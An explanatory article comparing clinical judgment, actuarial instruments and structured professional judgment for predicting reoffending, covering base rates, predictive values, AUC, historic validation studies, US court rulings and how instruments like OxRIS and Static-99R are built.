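# Actuarial versus clinical judgment in predicting reoffending

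## Three ways to forecast reoffending and how a forecast is scored

Recidivism, or reoffending, is committing a new offence after an earlier one. Researchers usually count it as a new arrest, charge or conviction within a set period. Courts forecast it when they pass sentence, parole boards when they decide whom to release, and secure hospitals when they decide whom to keep. There are three ways to make the forecast. In unaided judgment, which the older literature calls clinical judgment, an assessor chooses, weighs and combines the facts without a set method. An actuarial instrument is a fixed list of scored items, with a fixed rule for adding the scores and a table of the reoffending rates observed in past groups. In structured professional judgment (SPJ), the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors, then uses their own judgment to reach an overall conclusion.

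Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first direct comparison of these methods to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons and set the terms of the current debate over which method works best.

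### One parole case

Suppose a man of 52 comes before California's parole board. He has served 24 years of a life sentence for killing a shopkeeper in a robbery. He had four convictions before that, used heroin in his twenties, broke a prison rule last year and has since finished a course on violence. The state's corrections department (CDCR) publishes reoffending figures for people in his position in *Recidivism Rates for Individuals Released Through Board of Parole Hearings Processes* (2026). Under the legal test, which is also in that report, the board must find him suitable for release unless he poses a current, unreasonable risk to the public.

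A psychologist who works by unaided judgment reads the file and talks to him for an hour or two. She may notice that he describes the killing without excuses, decide that the course has changed him, and treat the broken rule as trivial. A colleague might dwell on the broken rule. No procedure settles which facts count or how much. This method is usually called "unstructured" judgment. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014), in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, find the word slightly misleading, because a clinician may well impose a structure, though it varies from clinician to clinician and perhaps from one patient to the next. Both are psychiatrists at English secure hospitals, and they credit the method with being flexible, quick and centred on the person.

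An actuarial scorer may never meet the prisoner. The instrument lists its items in advance, such as age at release, number of convictions and type of offence, and assigns points to each. The scorer adds the points and looks up what share of past prisoners with that total reoffended. Burgess used a very simple version, counting how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Under a method like this, a prisoner's apparent remorse counts only if it is on the list, and any two scorers who record the same facts get the same number. That number describes people with his score as a group and doesn't show whether he in particular would use violence again, or against whom.

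The SPJ assessor also starts from a list, such as the HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical and Risk Management scales) for violence. She rates each factor as absent, partly present or present, and may add one that is specific to this man. She then works out how the factors might lead him to violence and in what circumstances, and gives a summary rating of low, moderate or high. A total does not decide this rating, so she could rate a man with two serious factors higher than a man with a longer list of mild ones.

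### Collecting facts and combining them

Meehl classified these methods by how a forecaster combines facts. Collecting the facts is a separate choice, so a formula can use interviews and a clinician can use records. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) states explicitly that "clinical" and "statistical" refer to the way of combining data, not to its source.

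An interview can therefore feed a formula. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, as Dawes and his co-authors describe, a parole interviewer read the reports of the prison staff and a case analyst, met the prisoner, and rated him on scales of four or five points for his prognosis under supervision, his risk of future crime, his risk of dangerous crime and his potential for assault. Every one of those ratings was an impression. If a board member reads them and ponders, the combination is clinical. If a clerk adds them up and recommends release below a set total, the combination is mechanical, although no fact in the sum is any harder than before. (Pennsylvania went the first way. The board followed the interviewer's final recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions.)

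An older study used even more subjective information. In 1941, Wittman built a scale to forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Grove and Meehl report that its 30 variables came from the patient's social history and a psychiatric examination. They ranged from the fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to the Freudian question of whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on what earlier studies had emphasised. The scale correctly forecast the outcome for about 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with about 52% for the psychiatric staff, who made their forecasts together in a meeting.

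Mechanical combination covers any explicit rule that always turns the same facts into the same forecast, such as a regression equation, an unweighted count or a computer program. The rule need not come from data, so "refuse anyone with more than five convictions" is mechanical even if a board made it up. Actuarial instruments are a narrower category because they also need the observed rates. SPJ prescribes much of how information is collected but leaves the assessor to combine it, so it is a clinical method in Meehl's terms, though far more disciplined than unaided judgment.

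This distinction is less clear than it sounds. Dawes and colleagues concede that nearly every input to a statistical model involves some human coding, and that it is hard to say whether an overall impression of a person is a fact to enter or already a combination of facts. The Pennsylvania interviewer, for example, had presumably combined several facts in her head when she rated "assaultive potential". The distinction still identifies who or what takes the last step, from the recorded facts to the forecast.

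### Outcome, period and group

A numerical forecast of reoffending must specify what counts as reoffending, over what period, and in which group. The base rate, the share of that group that reoffends within that period, varies greatly with each of these choices.

California's figures show how much the choice of outcome matters. CDCR's *Statewide Recidivism Report for Individuals Released in Fiscal Year 2020-21* (2026) covers about 30,000 people for three years after they left prison. Police arrested 62.4% of them, courts convicted 39.5%, and 20.4% went back to prison. A forecast of 40% for the average member of this group would be about right for conviction, much too low for arrest, and nearly double the actual rate of return to prison. Some definitions also count conduct that is not a crime. In the Pennsylvania study, about a quarter of parolees "failed" within a year, but failure included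 absconding and technical violations, which are breaches of parole conditions.

The base rate also depends on how serious an offence must be to count. California released 1,088 people that year from indeterminate sentences, the kind our man is serving, and courts convicted 41 of them within three years. Nineteen of those convictions were for misdemeanours. Eight were for felonies against persons, so a board that worries mainly about serious violence faces a base rate of about 0.7% of the people released.

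A longer follow-up period gives a higher reoffending rate, and the increase can be surprisingly large. For the same 1,088 people, the conviction rate was 0.5% after one year, 1.6% after two and 3.8% after three. Nationally, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) reports that 62% of released prisoners were arrested within three years and 71% within five.

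A reoffending rate also depends on who is in the group. California's parole board released 1,204 people after a full suitability hearing, and 3.8% had a new conviction within three years. It approved another 823, all serving fixed terms for nonviolent offences, after a review on paper, and 36.8% of them had a new conviction in the same period. Most of the people in the first group had gone to prison for violence. CDCR attributes the gap partly to age and length of stay. In the group that had hearings, 86% were 40 or older when they left, and most had served at least twenty years. A group this old would probably have a low rate under any board, so the 3.8% is not a measure of the board's skill. It also leaves out the applicants the board kept in prison, and nobody can observe what they would have done outside. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every reoffending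 rate drawn from people whom somebody chose to release.

American states make these choices differently. According to *50 States, 1 Goal*, a compilation by the CSG Justice Center, a policy organisation that works with state governments, 33 states count a return to state prison for any reason within three years. Kentucky and North Carolina stop at two years, Georgia counts only felony reconvictions, and Alaska includes people who leave its jails. Alaska's 57% and Oregon's 12% recidivism rates therefore measure different things, and an instrument that forecasts well in one state may look badly wrong in another simply because the two states define reoffending differently.

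### What official records miss

Every rate above comes from records of what the authorities did. *Recidivism At a Glance* (2026), from Virginia's corrections department (VADOC), describes the limits of three kinds of record. Arrests appear in the police database without delay, but an arrest shows only contact with the police and may end in a dismissed charge or an acquittal. A conviction is better evidence of a new crime, but it appears later because courts are slow. Virginia's re-incarceration figures include technical violations and sentences for crimes committed before release. The department waits at least four years before it calculates a three-year rate.

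A study that relies on one state's records also misses arrests in other states. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 11% of the prisoners released in 2012 were arrested within five years outside the state that had released them. California's arrest and conviction rates leave out 539 people who had no automated criminal record. Its breakdown by type of crime uses only the first conviction episode, so a person convicted of a misdemeanour in the first year and a felony in the second is counted under misdemeanours.

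The largest gap is crime that nobody reports or solves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in the courts, add that the gap varies with each district's police resources. An instrument can then seem to forecast offending when it partly forecasts policing. They put more trust in outcomes that depend less on law enforcement, such as failing to appear in court or to comply with parole conditions. That seems right for court appearances but more doubtful for parole conditions, because officials decide how to respond to a breach. California's return-to-prison rate fell substantially when the state changed its policy on parole violations under a reform called Realignment, a fall that required no change in parolees' behaviour.

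The pandemic closed courts and altered policing throughout the follow-up of the 2020–21 group, and CDCR attributes the historically low rates of those years partly to the pandemic.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be checked once the outcome, the period and the group are fixed. The simplest case is an instrument that labels each person high or low risk. Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders the instrument labelled high risk, and specificity is the share of non-reoffenders it labelled low risk. Both measures group people by outcome. A parole board knows a person's label but not the outcome, so it needs the predictive values, which group people by label. The positive predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and the negative predictive value is the share of people labelled low risk who do not.

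Suppose an instrument with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity is applied to two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rate of reoffending.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 100 | 500 |
| of these, labelled high risk | 70 | 350 |
| People who do not reoffend | 900 | 500 |
| of these, labelled high risk | 270 | 150 |
| All labelled high risk | 340 | 500 |
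| Positive predictive value | 21% | 70% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 70% |

In the first group the instrument labels 340 people high risk, and 70 of them reoffend. The other 270 are false positives. They outnumber the true positives because 30% of a large number (900) exceeds 70% of a small one (100). In general, the positive predictive value equals

sensitivity × base rate ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

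The same calculation is simpler with odds. Reoffenders get the high-risk label 70% of the time and others 30% of the time, so the label multiplies the odds of reoffending by 7/3 in any group. Odds of 1 to 9 become 7 to 27, which is 7 in 34, or 21%. Even odds become 7 to 3, or 70%. In a group like California's, with 3.8% reconvicted, about 8% of the people labeled high-risk would be reconvicted.

A better instrument helps less than one might hope. Roychowdhury and Adshead consider one with sensitivity and specificity of 90%, far above anything in use, at a base rate of 10%. It flags 180 people in 1,000, and 90 of them turn out to be violent. They compare the resulting 50% to a coin toss, but this understates the instrument's accuracy, because a coin would flag people at random and only 10% of those flagged would be violent. The benchmark for a positive predictive value is the base rate, and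 even the 21% in the table is about twice that.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that turn out correct, is 70% in both columns of the table. It is a poor guide because someone who called all 1,000 people low risk would be right 90% of the time in the first group but would identify no reoffenders.

Most studies report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible cut-off between low and high scores. Researchers like the AUC because they don't have to choose a cut-off first. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that choosing one is a value judgment about which errors are worse. An AUC of 0.75 means that the reoffender would score higher in 75%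 of such random pairs, not that the instrument identifies 75% of reoffenders or that 75% of the people it flags will reoffend.

The AUC also does not reflect the change from 21% to 70%. In the example, 100 reoffenders and 900 others form 90,000 possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The reoffender has the high label and the other person the low one in 44,100 pairs, both have the same label in 37,800, and the order is wrong in 8,100. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUC of 0.70. With 500 of each there are 250,000 pairs, but the proportions are the same (49% right, 42% tied and 9% wrong), so the AUC is again 0.70. The AUC does not depend on how common reoffenders are in the group, because every pair contains one of each.

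Many instruments give a probability for each score as well as a label. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the reoffending rates later observed. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% forecast reoffend, and likewise for the other forecasts. The AUC doesn't measure calibration either. Suppose an instrument gives three groups forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30%, and they reoffend at those rates. Doubling every forecast would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but each probability would be twice what it should be. A court given a forecast of 60% would have no means of telling that the actual rate was 30%. Few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

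### Four instruments at different base rates

A Swiss-led team applied this arithmetic to real data. Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of base rates*, gathered 102 studies with 92,720 people on four established instruments. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) forecasts offending in general, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) forecasts violence, the Static-99R forecasts sexual offences, and the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) forecasts violence against a partner. Their median AUCs were similar, ranging from 0.68 to 0.71. Labels for the size of this effect are not much help, because the team calls it medium, whereas Roychowdhury and Adshead count 0.7 and above as large.

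Only 24 of the studies contained enough detail to calculate sensitivity and false positive rates. The team pooled these, then searched official statistics and published research for the lowest and highest recent base rates for each kind of offence, and worked out what a label would mean at each rate.

| Instrument | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Base rate, low and high | Positive predictive value, low and high | Negative predictive value, low and high |
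|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | 64.1% | 43.1% | 27%, 53% | 35.5%, 62.6% | 81.0%, 58.3% |
| ODARA | 81.5% | 39.4% | 13%, 46% | 23.6%, 63.8% | 93.3%, 79.4% |
| VRAG | 61.8% | 30.2% | 13%, 21% | 23.4%, 35.2% | 92.4%, 87.3% |
| Static-99R | 46.4% | 13.8% | 2%, 13% | 6.4%, 33.4% | 98.7%, 91.5% |

The share of high-risk labels that prove correct varies most, in relative terms, for the Static-99R. At a base rate of 2%, found in national German figures, about one person in sixteen with a high-risk label is reconvicted of a sexual offence. At 13%, the rate among high-risk Australian offenders with mental disorders, the share is one in three. The VRAG illustrates the problem with calibration. In the group of Canadian prisoners and psychiatric patients used to develop it, 31% reoffended violently, and at that rate 47.9% of high-risk labels would be correct. The recent rates the team found are much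 lower, at 13% in Austria and 21% in Germany, so an assessor in either country who quotes the original table is likely to overstate the risk.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Each row rests on five to seven samples. The studies used different cutoffs for "high risk", from 4 to 7 points on the ODARA, and several did not report their cutoff. For the Static-99R, the 95% confidence interval on the false positive rate runs from 3.4% to 42.0%. By the team's own assessment, up to half of the studies may carry a risk of bias. The calculation also holds sensitivity and the false positive rate constant while the base rate changes, but a population with less reoffending may differ in other ways that change both. These problems don't change the direction of the effect, which follows from the formula.

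Weber and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a risk score should also give its positive predictive value and explain what that implies for the case. They recommend that courts read the score mainly as a person's rank among comparable offenders, and treat the expected reoffending rates in the manuals with caution. They also think the instruments are most useful for identifying people who need no further assessment, because the negative predictive values are so high. Those values, too, should be compared with the base rate. Where 2% reoffend, a board that called everyone low risk would be right 98% of the time, and the Static-99R raises this to 98.7%. The LSI-R's negative predictive value at its low base rate is only 81%, but calling everyone low risk would be right 73% of the time, so the LSI-R adds more. By the same comparison, the Static-99R's positive predictive value of 6.4% is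 better than it looks, since it is about three times the rate for the whole group, even though about fifteen of every sixteen people it flags will not be reconvicted of a sexual offence in the period.

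## Forecasting from an interview and a case file

In unaided judgment, an assessor reads the file, interviews the person, forms a story that explains the past violence, and tells a court or board how dangerous the person is. The psychologist John Monahan illustrates these steps with an invented patient in *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981).

Mr Smith is 20 and works on an assembly line. Police have arrested him twice for assault and once for public drunkenness. One day he arrives at work drunk and hours late, and his foreman, Mr Brown, fires him. Smith goes after Brown with a crowbar until the police overpower him. A psychiatric unit holds Smith for 72 hours, and its staff want to keep him for another 14 days. He objects, and a judge asks an outside clinician whether he is likely to be violent.

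The clinician reads the hospital records and the police report, talks to the ward staff and interviews Smith for about an hour. Smith paces the room, insists that Brown was holding him back out of envy, and says he will confront him at the first opportunity. He denies owning a gun but says he could easily get a friend's. The clinician thinks Smith turns violent when he is drunk and someone in authority humiliates him in front of others, and that these conditions could recur when he meets Brown. The clinician tells the judge that Smith is "more likely than not" to do someone serious bodily harm within two weeks, and that the victim will probably be Brown.

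Monahan meant this as a model of good practice. His clinician works through 14 set questions, a more orderly method than most clinicians used at the time. Monahan cites a survey of more than 1,200 Californian psychologists and psychiatrists, who had trouble saying what standards they used. But even in his model case, there is no rule for combining the 14 answers into a conclusion, and errors can enter at every step.

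### How each step goes wrong

The file contains far more than an assessor can weigh, so a few facts tend to dominate. According to Cohen (1996), forecasts in the 1970s rested on interviews that concentrated on one or two variables, usually the type of offence and the psychiatric diagnosis. Diagnosis was a poor choice, because Monahan found no apparent link between mental illness and violence in people with no history of violence, although later research found a substantially higher risk when serious mental illness is combined with drug or alcohol abuse. Reading more of the file may not help. In a 1966 experiment that Monahan describes, psychologists forecast students' grades from four facts, such as rank in high school, and then with 18 more, such as the father's education. With all 22, they were more confident but less accurate.

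The interview adds cues that are vivid and may be nearly worthless. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes a survey of 151 Dutch forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about sexual offenders. They gave more weight to a lack of empathy for the victim than to never having had an intimate relationship, which is a better predictor. Research has not linked lack of empathy to sexual reoffending at all. It does make a man look bad, and the article suggests that the experts' moral judgment of him affected their forecast. (Remorse raises the same problem in reverse, which a later section takes up.)

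Once an assessor has settled on an account of the offender, confirmation bias leads them to notice evidence that fits it and discount the rest. In 1993 a Dutch court convicted a man called Thomas of an arson in which nobody was hurt, and sentenced him to four years in prison followed by involuntary treatment. Professionals kept judging him too dangerous to release until 2008. According to an article in In-Mind, many psychologists at the time believed that arsonists were very disturbed, sexually perverse and very likely to reoffend. An assessor who starts from that belief can interpret calmness in an interview as concealment and anger as proof of danger. The article says that a risk tool would probably have rated Thomas as low risk. This suggests that much of the case against him came from a general belief about arsonists, though it doesn't show that he was safe.

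The last step is to state a level of danger, and assessors tend to neglect the base rate when they do this. If 10% of a group will be violent and the evidence about one member is unreliable, the forecast for that member should stay close to 10%. Monahan calls the base rate the most important single piece of information in a forecast, but his own example shows how hard it is to base a forecast on one. Smith's clinician finds no published rate for men like him and settles on about 80%, based on loosely related research and clinical experience. That figure already supports a forecast of "more likely than not" without any further evidence about Smith. The one published rate Monahan offers is 10.5%, for violent crime among prisoners released in Michigan. If the clinician had started there, the facts about Smith would have had to multiply the odds of violence by more than eight to reach an even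 chance. Smith had threatened to kill a man only days earlier, so his risk was surely well above that of an average parolee, but the clinician's forecast depended mostly on the guess of 80%.

Courts made forecasting harder by asking clinicians for a yes or a no. In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (2000), the sociologist Henry Steadman recalls typical questions from judges, such as "Tell me, is he dangerous or not?" When Monahan wrote, no American state had specified how probable violence had to be before a hospital could commit someone as dangerous. Each clinician therefore chose a threshold, usually without stating it. In a study of court reports on defendants' competence to stand trial and criminal responsibility, 55% included a forecast of dangerousness that the court had not requested.

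Practice does little to correct these errors, because assessors rarely learn how their forecasts turned out. Mistaken forecasts that keep someone locked up stay hidden, which is the selective labels problem again. Nearly all the mistakes that come to light are failures to predict violence. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes four defendants in Albany, New York, whom hospitals had treated in the early 1970s. After their release or return for trial, two allegedly killed someone, one killed himself in jail and one ranted in court for 20 minutes. The local newspaper concluded that psychiatrists who could not recognise dangerous patients should not hold their posts. Newspapers don't report on harmless patients who stay in hospital, so a cautious psychiatrist who overpredicts violence will seem to have a nearly perfect record.

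### The early tests

In 1966 a US Supreme Court ruling unintentionally tested psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness in a way that psychiatrists could not have arranged themselves. New York had kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in an institution for the criminally insane after his sentence ended, without a new hearing on whether he was dangerous. The Court ruled that this denied him equal protection of the law, so the state had to move 967 patients in his position from maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. They had spent an average of 14 years in custody, and two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous. The receiving hospitals set up secure wards and gave their staff judo lessons.

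These preparations were largely unnecessary. Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four and a half years and found that 20% assaulted someone in that time, in hospital or outside, including assaults that caused no injury. Only 24 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital. Among 121 who left hospital altogether, courts convicted nine of a crime during a follow-up that averaged two and a half years, and only one of those crimes was violent.

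Cocozza and Steadman then tested psychiatrists' explicit forecasts for 256 New York defendants charged with felonies and found unfit to stand trial. Two psychiatrists examined each defendant, and they judged about 60% dangerous. Over three years, 42% of the "dangerous" group were assaultive in their first hospital, compared with 36% of the others. Among those released, police arrested 13 of 96 "dangerous" defendants (14%) for a violent crime, compared with 11 of 70 in the other group (16%).

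The sample is too small to fully support Steadman's conclusion that the forecasts "were not accurate at all". A 95% confidence interval for the difference in violent arrests runs from about 13 percentage points lower in the "dangerous" group to about 9 points higher, so the psychiatrists may have had a little skill that the study could not detect. But the result does rule out the skill that courts assumed they had.

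Monahan reviewed the early research in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*. Five of the groups in the review were made up of people whom clinicians had judged dangerous or institutions had held as dangerous.

| Group | Number considered dangerous | Follow-up | What counted | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater, Massachusetts | 49 | 5 years | Serious assault | 34.7% |
| Patuxent, Maryland | 221 | 3 years | Any new offence | 46% |
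| Baxstrom patients, New York | 967 | 4 years | Any assault | 20% |
| Pennsylvania patients freed by a similar ruling | 438 | 4 years | Injuring another person | 14% |
| Unfit defendants, New York | 96 | 3 years | Arrest for violent crime | 14% |

Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* that Monahan used five studies of this kind to reach the estimate that made his 1981 book famous. He estimated that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence. He limited the claim to predictions over several years about people in institutions who had a mental illness and had already been violent. The estimate does not cover forecasts that someone will be safe, or a two-week forecast like the one about Smith.

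### What "one in three" measures

Monahan's figure is a positive predictive value, so it means little without the base rate. At Bridgewater, a centre that held mostly convicted sex offenders, a team of psychiatrists, psychologists and a social worker advised against releasing 49 patients whom the courts then released. About 35% of them committed a serious assault, so the team was wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. Of 386 patients whom the team recommended for release, 8% committed a serious assault. The rate across both groups was about 11%, so the patients the team advised against releasing were violent at about three times the average rate.

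By that measure the Bridgewater team looks skilled, but Steadman points out that the comparison is flawed because some patients had much less time to offend than others. Some with favourable reports spent most of the follow-up period in treatment and only 5 to 11 months at liberty, while some with unfavourable reports were at liberty for 18 to 24 months. The psychiatrists in the study of unfit defendants, by contrast, did no better than the base rate of about 14%.

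The Baxstrom and Pennsylvania results have a different weakness, because they test decisions to detain rather than forecasts. Such a decision depends on the probability of violence but also on how bad the violence would be, whether the patient needs treatment, whether he has anywhere to live, and who will take the blame if something happens. If a hospital keeps a man because it sees a 20% chance of assault, its estimate may be right even if he never assaults anyone. The signed papers certified that the patients met a legal standard, not that they would be violent in the next four years. Many of the patients had also been in custody so long that they were well past the age at which violence peaks. Viljoen and colleagues checked 46 studies of unaided judgment and found that many had likewise used legal or administrative decisions in place of anyone's stated forecast.

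Follow-up records also missed some violence. Monahan cites a survey of crime victims in eight American cities, who reported only 40% to 50% of violent crimes to the police. Officers also sometimes took a violent patient to hospital instead of arresting him. Some predictions counted as false alarms were therefore probably correct.

### The correction

Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), at the University of Pittsburgh, ran a better test in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*. They took patients whom clinicians in a psychiatric emergency department had judged likely to be violent and matched them with patients of the same age, race, sex and admission status who had caused no such concern. They followed both groups in the community for six months, checking official records and interviewing the patients and people who knew them. Of the patients who had worried the clinicians, 53%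 were violent, compared with 36% of the others.

With groups of equal size, these rates mean that the clinicians had flagged 60% of the patients who became violent and 42% of those who did not, which gives an AUC of about 0.59, only slightly better than chance. The matching made the test harder, because the clinicians could not improve their score by knowing that young men are more violent than older women. They did clearly better than chance with men but not with women, which Steadman, in a 2000 lecture, attributed to their underestimating how often the women were violent.

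Douglas Mossman reached a similar conclusion in 1994 by reanalysing the older studies with the methods behind the AUC, which the base rate does not affect. He found that clinicians could tell violent from nonviolent patients with "a modest, better-than-chance level of accuracy", as Viljoen and colleagues quote him. Statistical methods did better than clinicians in both his data and the Pittsburgh data.

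Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Assessment for Future Offending*, report that about two-thirds of clinicians' predictions of violence were wrong in the 1970s and 47% in later research, which they call a modest improvement. This drop does not necessarily mean that clinicians became better at prediction, because researchers find more violence when they ask patients about it than when they count arrests, and a higher base rate is enough to make more predictions of violence correct. In the Pittsburgh sample, about 45% of patients were violent, so a flagged patient was only about 1.2 times as likely to be violent as the average patient. The Bridgewater team's predictions of violence were wrong more often, but the same ratio was much higher in its data, which were flawed.

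### Whether the interview adds accuracy

None of these studies separates the effect of the interview from that of the file. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) did so in *Belief in the unstructured interview* for an easier problem, forecasting students' grades. Their participants predicted the semester grade averages of two fellow students. They had useful background facts about both, including earlier grades, and interviewed one of them, asking whatever they liked. Their predictions were less accurate for the student they had interviewed.

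In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly used a random system to answer the questions. The interviewers were as confident in their impressions as those who had heard honest answers. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, the ability to fit almost anything a person says into a coherent picture. They attribute the loss of accuracy to dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to give less weight to predictive facts. In a second study, people who only watched a random interview made sense of it nearly as readily. In a third, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

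The participants in these experiments were students forecasting grades. Past grades predict future grades well, so an interview could hardly improve the forecasts but could make them much worse. Records predict violence less well, which leaves more room for an interview to help. Still, the experiments show that an interviewer's confidence is no evidence that the interview was informative, and I know of no reason to expect clinicians to be different.

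An interview can also supply facts that no record contains. Only Smith could say that he meant to confront Brown and could get a gun. Monahan recommends asking open questions, such as what is the most violent thing the person has ever done, because much violence is unknown to the police. An interviewer can also learn what triggers the person's violence, such as drink, an insult or the end of a relationship, and whether the trigger is likely to recur soon. The clinician can then make a conditional forecast, of the kind the Pittsburgh group studied, giving one level of risk if the patient stays sober and another if he does not.

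Facts from an interview need checking, since a person who wants to go home has reason to distort them. Monahan advises comparing them with police and hospital records and with what a spouse or friend says. The psychiatrist Harry Kozol, who led the Bridgewater work, compared each patient's account of an assault with the victim's, and wrote that his team made its most serious errors when it ignored the details of the assault.

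### Barefoot and Coble

In Texas, a jury could impose a death sentence only if it found that the defendant would probably commit further violence. At Thomas Barefoot's murder trial, two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered hypothetical questions based on the facts of his case and told the jury he would be violent again. Barefoot argued on appeal that psychiatrists, individually and as a group, were not competent to make such forecasts. The American Psychiatric Association supported him and told the Supreme Court that such long-term forecasts were likely to be wrong in a large majority of cases.

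The Supreme Court ruled against Barefoot in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). It saw little sense in the claim that psychiatrists, of all the people who might have an opinion, knew too little to testify, and compared excluding them to asking it to "disinvent the wheel". It also reasoned that juries could judge how reliable the testimony was. In dissent, Justice Blackmun relied on Monahan's finding that such testimony was wrong two times out of three. The majority's reasoning does not answer this objection, because a jury is likely to trust a doctor's forecast more than a neighbour's, and that trust is justified only if the doctor forecasts better. A year later, in *Schall v. Martin*, the Court also accepted judges' own unaided forecasts as grounds for detaining juveniles before trial.

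The rules on expert evidence then became stricter. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Court told federal judges to consider whether an expert's theory had been tested, whether it had been peer reviewed, what its error rate was, what standards governed its use, and how widely scientists accepted it. Heilbrun and colleagues report that in *Flores v. Johnson* (2000), Judge Emilio Garza wrote in a separate opinion that psychiatric forecasts of a murderer's future dangerousness appeared to fail on all five counts. The court decided the case on other grounds.

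A ruling that a forecast should have been excluded may not help the defendant, as *Coble v. Texas* (2011) shows. A psychiatrist, Richard Coons, told a Texas jury that Billie Coble would be dangerous, relying on unaided judgment and a meeting 18 years earlier. Coons used his own method and had never checked whether his past forecasts came true. The state's highest criminal court held that prosecutors had not shown the method to be reliable and that the trial judge should not have admitted the testimony. But it found the error harmless, given the other evidence, and upheld the death sentence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, although the American Psychological Association had urged it to, arguing that courts should not rely on unstructured judgments when structured tools offered "a modest advantage".

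## Building and scoring a statistical instrument

Unlike Richard Coons, who had never checked whether his forecasts came true, the makers of an actuarial instrument start with people whose later records they already know. They look for the facts that separated the reoffenders from the rest and turn those facts into a score for new cases.

### From old cases to a table of rates

OxRIS is a set of three free online calculators that estimate the risk of reoffending in men convicted of sexual offences. *Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences* (Yu, Molero and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made.

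The researchers used Sweden's national crime register to identify all 16,231 men convicted of a sexual offence between 1994 and 2013. They picked one of each man's sexual offence convictions at random, because using the first would have filled the sample with first offenders. They then followed each man from that conviction until he reoffended or died, or until the end of 2013. Over roughly three years, courts reconvicted 3.6% of the men of a sexual offence, 14.8% of a violent offence (a category that here includes sexual offences) and 31.4% of any offence.

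Earlier research suggested 13 candidate factors, among them age, unemployment, four kinds of criminal history, drug and alcohol disorders, and a parent's conviction for violence. All describe the man at or before his conviction, because a forecaster can't use later information.

The team then selected and weighted the factors with a Cox regression, a standard method for data on how long people go before an event, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of reoffending when the others stay the same. Nine factors had a statistically significant effect on violent reoffending: younger age, unemployment, being single, less education, an earlier sexual offence, an earlier nonviolent offence, earlier imprisonment, an alcohol disorder and a drug disorder. Earlier non-sexual violence is not among them, probably because violent men tend to have other convictions, prison terms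 and drug problems too, and a past assault adds little to the prediction once the model includes those.

To score a new man, the calculator multiplies each factor by its weight and adds the results. His probability of reoffending by time t is

1 − S(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉),

where the x's are his factors, the β's are the weights, and S(t) is the share of men with every factor at zero who have not reoffended by then. If S is 95% at three years and a man's factors triple his rate of reoffending, his probability is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

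That sum is tedious to do on paper, so older instruments use whole points and print a table of norms, which gives the reoffending rate for each total or band of totals. Raw rates are too erratic for this at the ends of the scale. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists eight samples in which only 73 of 4,037 men had the lowest Static-99R score. The current five-year rate for that score is 0.7%, so the expected number of reoffenders among those 73 men is about 0.5. The developers therefore fit a smooth curve to the rates across all scores and print the values from the curve.

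The last step is to test the model on people whose data were not used to build it. Yu and colleagues had set aside 3,557 men, chosen by region, for this purpose. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.77, as good as among the 12,674 men used to build the model, and the predicted probabilities were close to the observed rates. This was a fairly easy test, because both groups came from the same country, years and registers.

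### One point per factor or fitted weights

An instrument can count risk factors instead of weighting them by regression. Burgess's 1928 scale gave every factor one point, and many later instruments score in a similar way. Counting changes the ranking of people less than one might expect. Suppose three factors have true weights of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. They can occur in eight combinations, which form 28 pairs. A simple count puts 22 of these pairs in the same order as the weights do, ties the other six, and reverses none. Reversals appear when one factor is much stronger than the rest. If the first weight were 2.0, a person with only that factor would be riskier than a person with both of the others (1.6), but the count would rank the first person lower.

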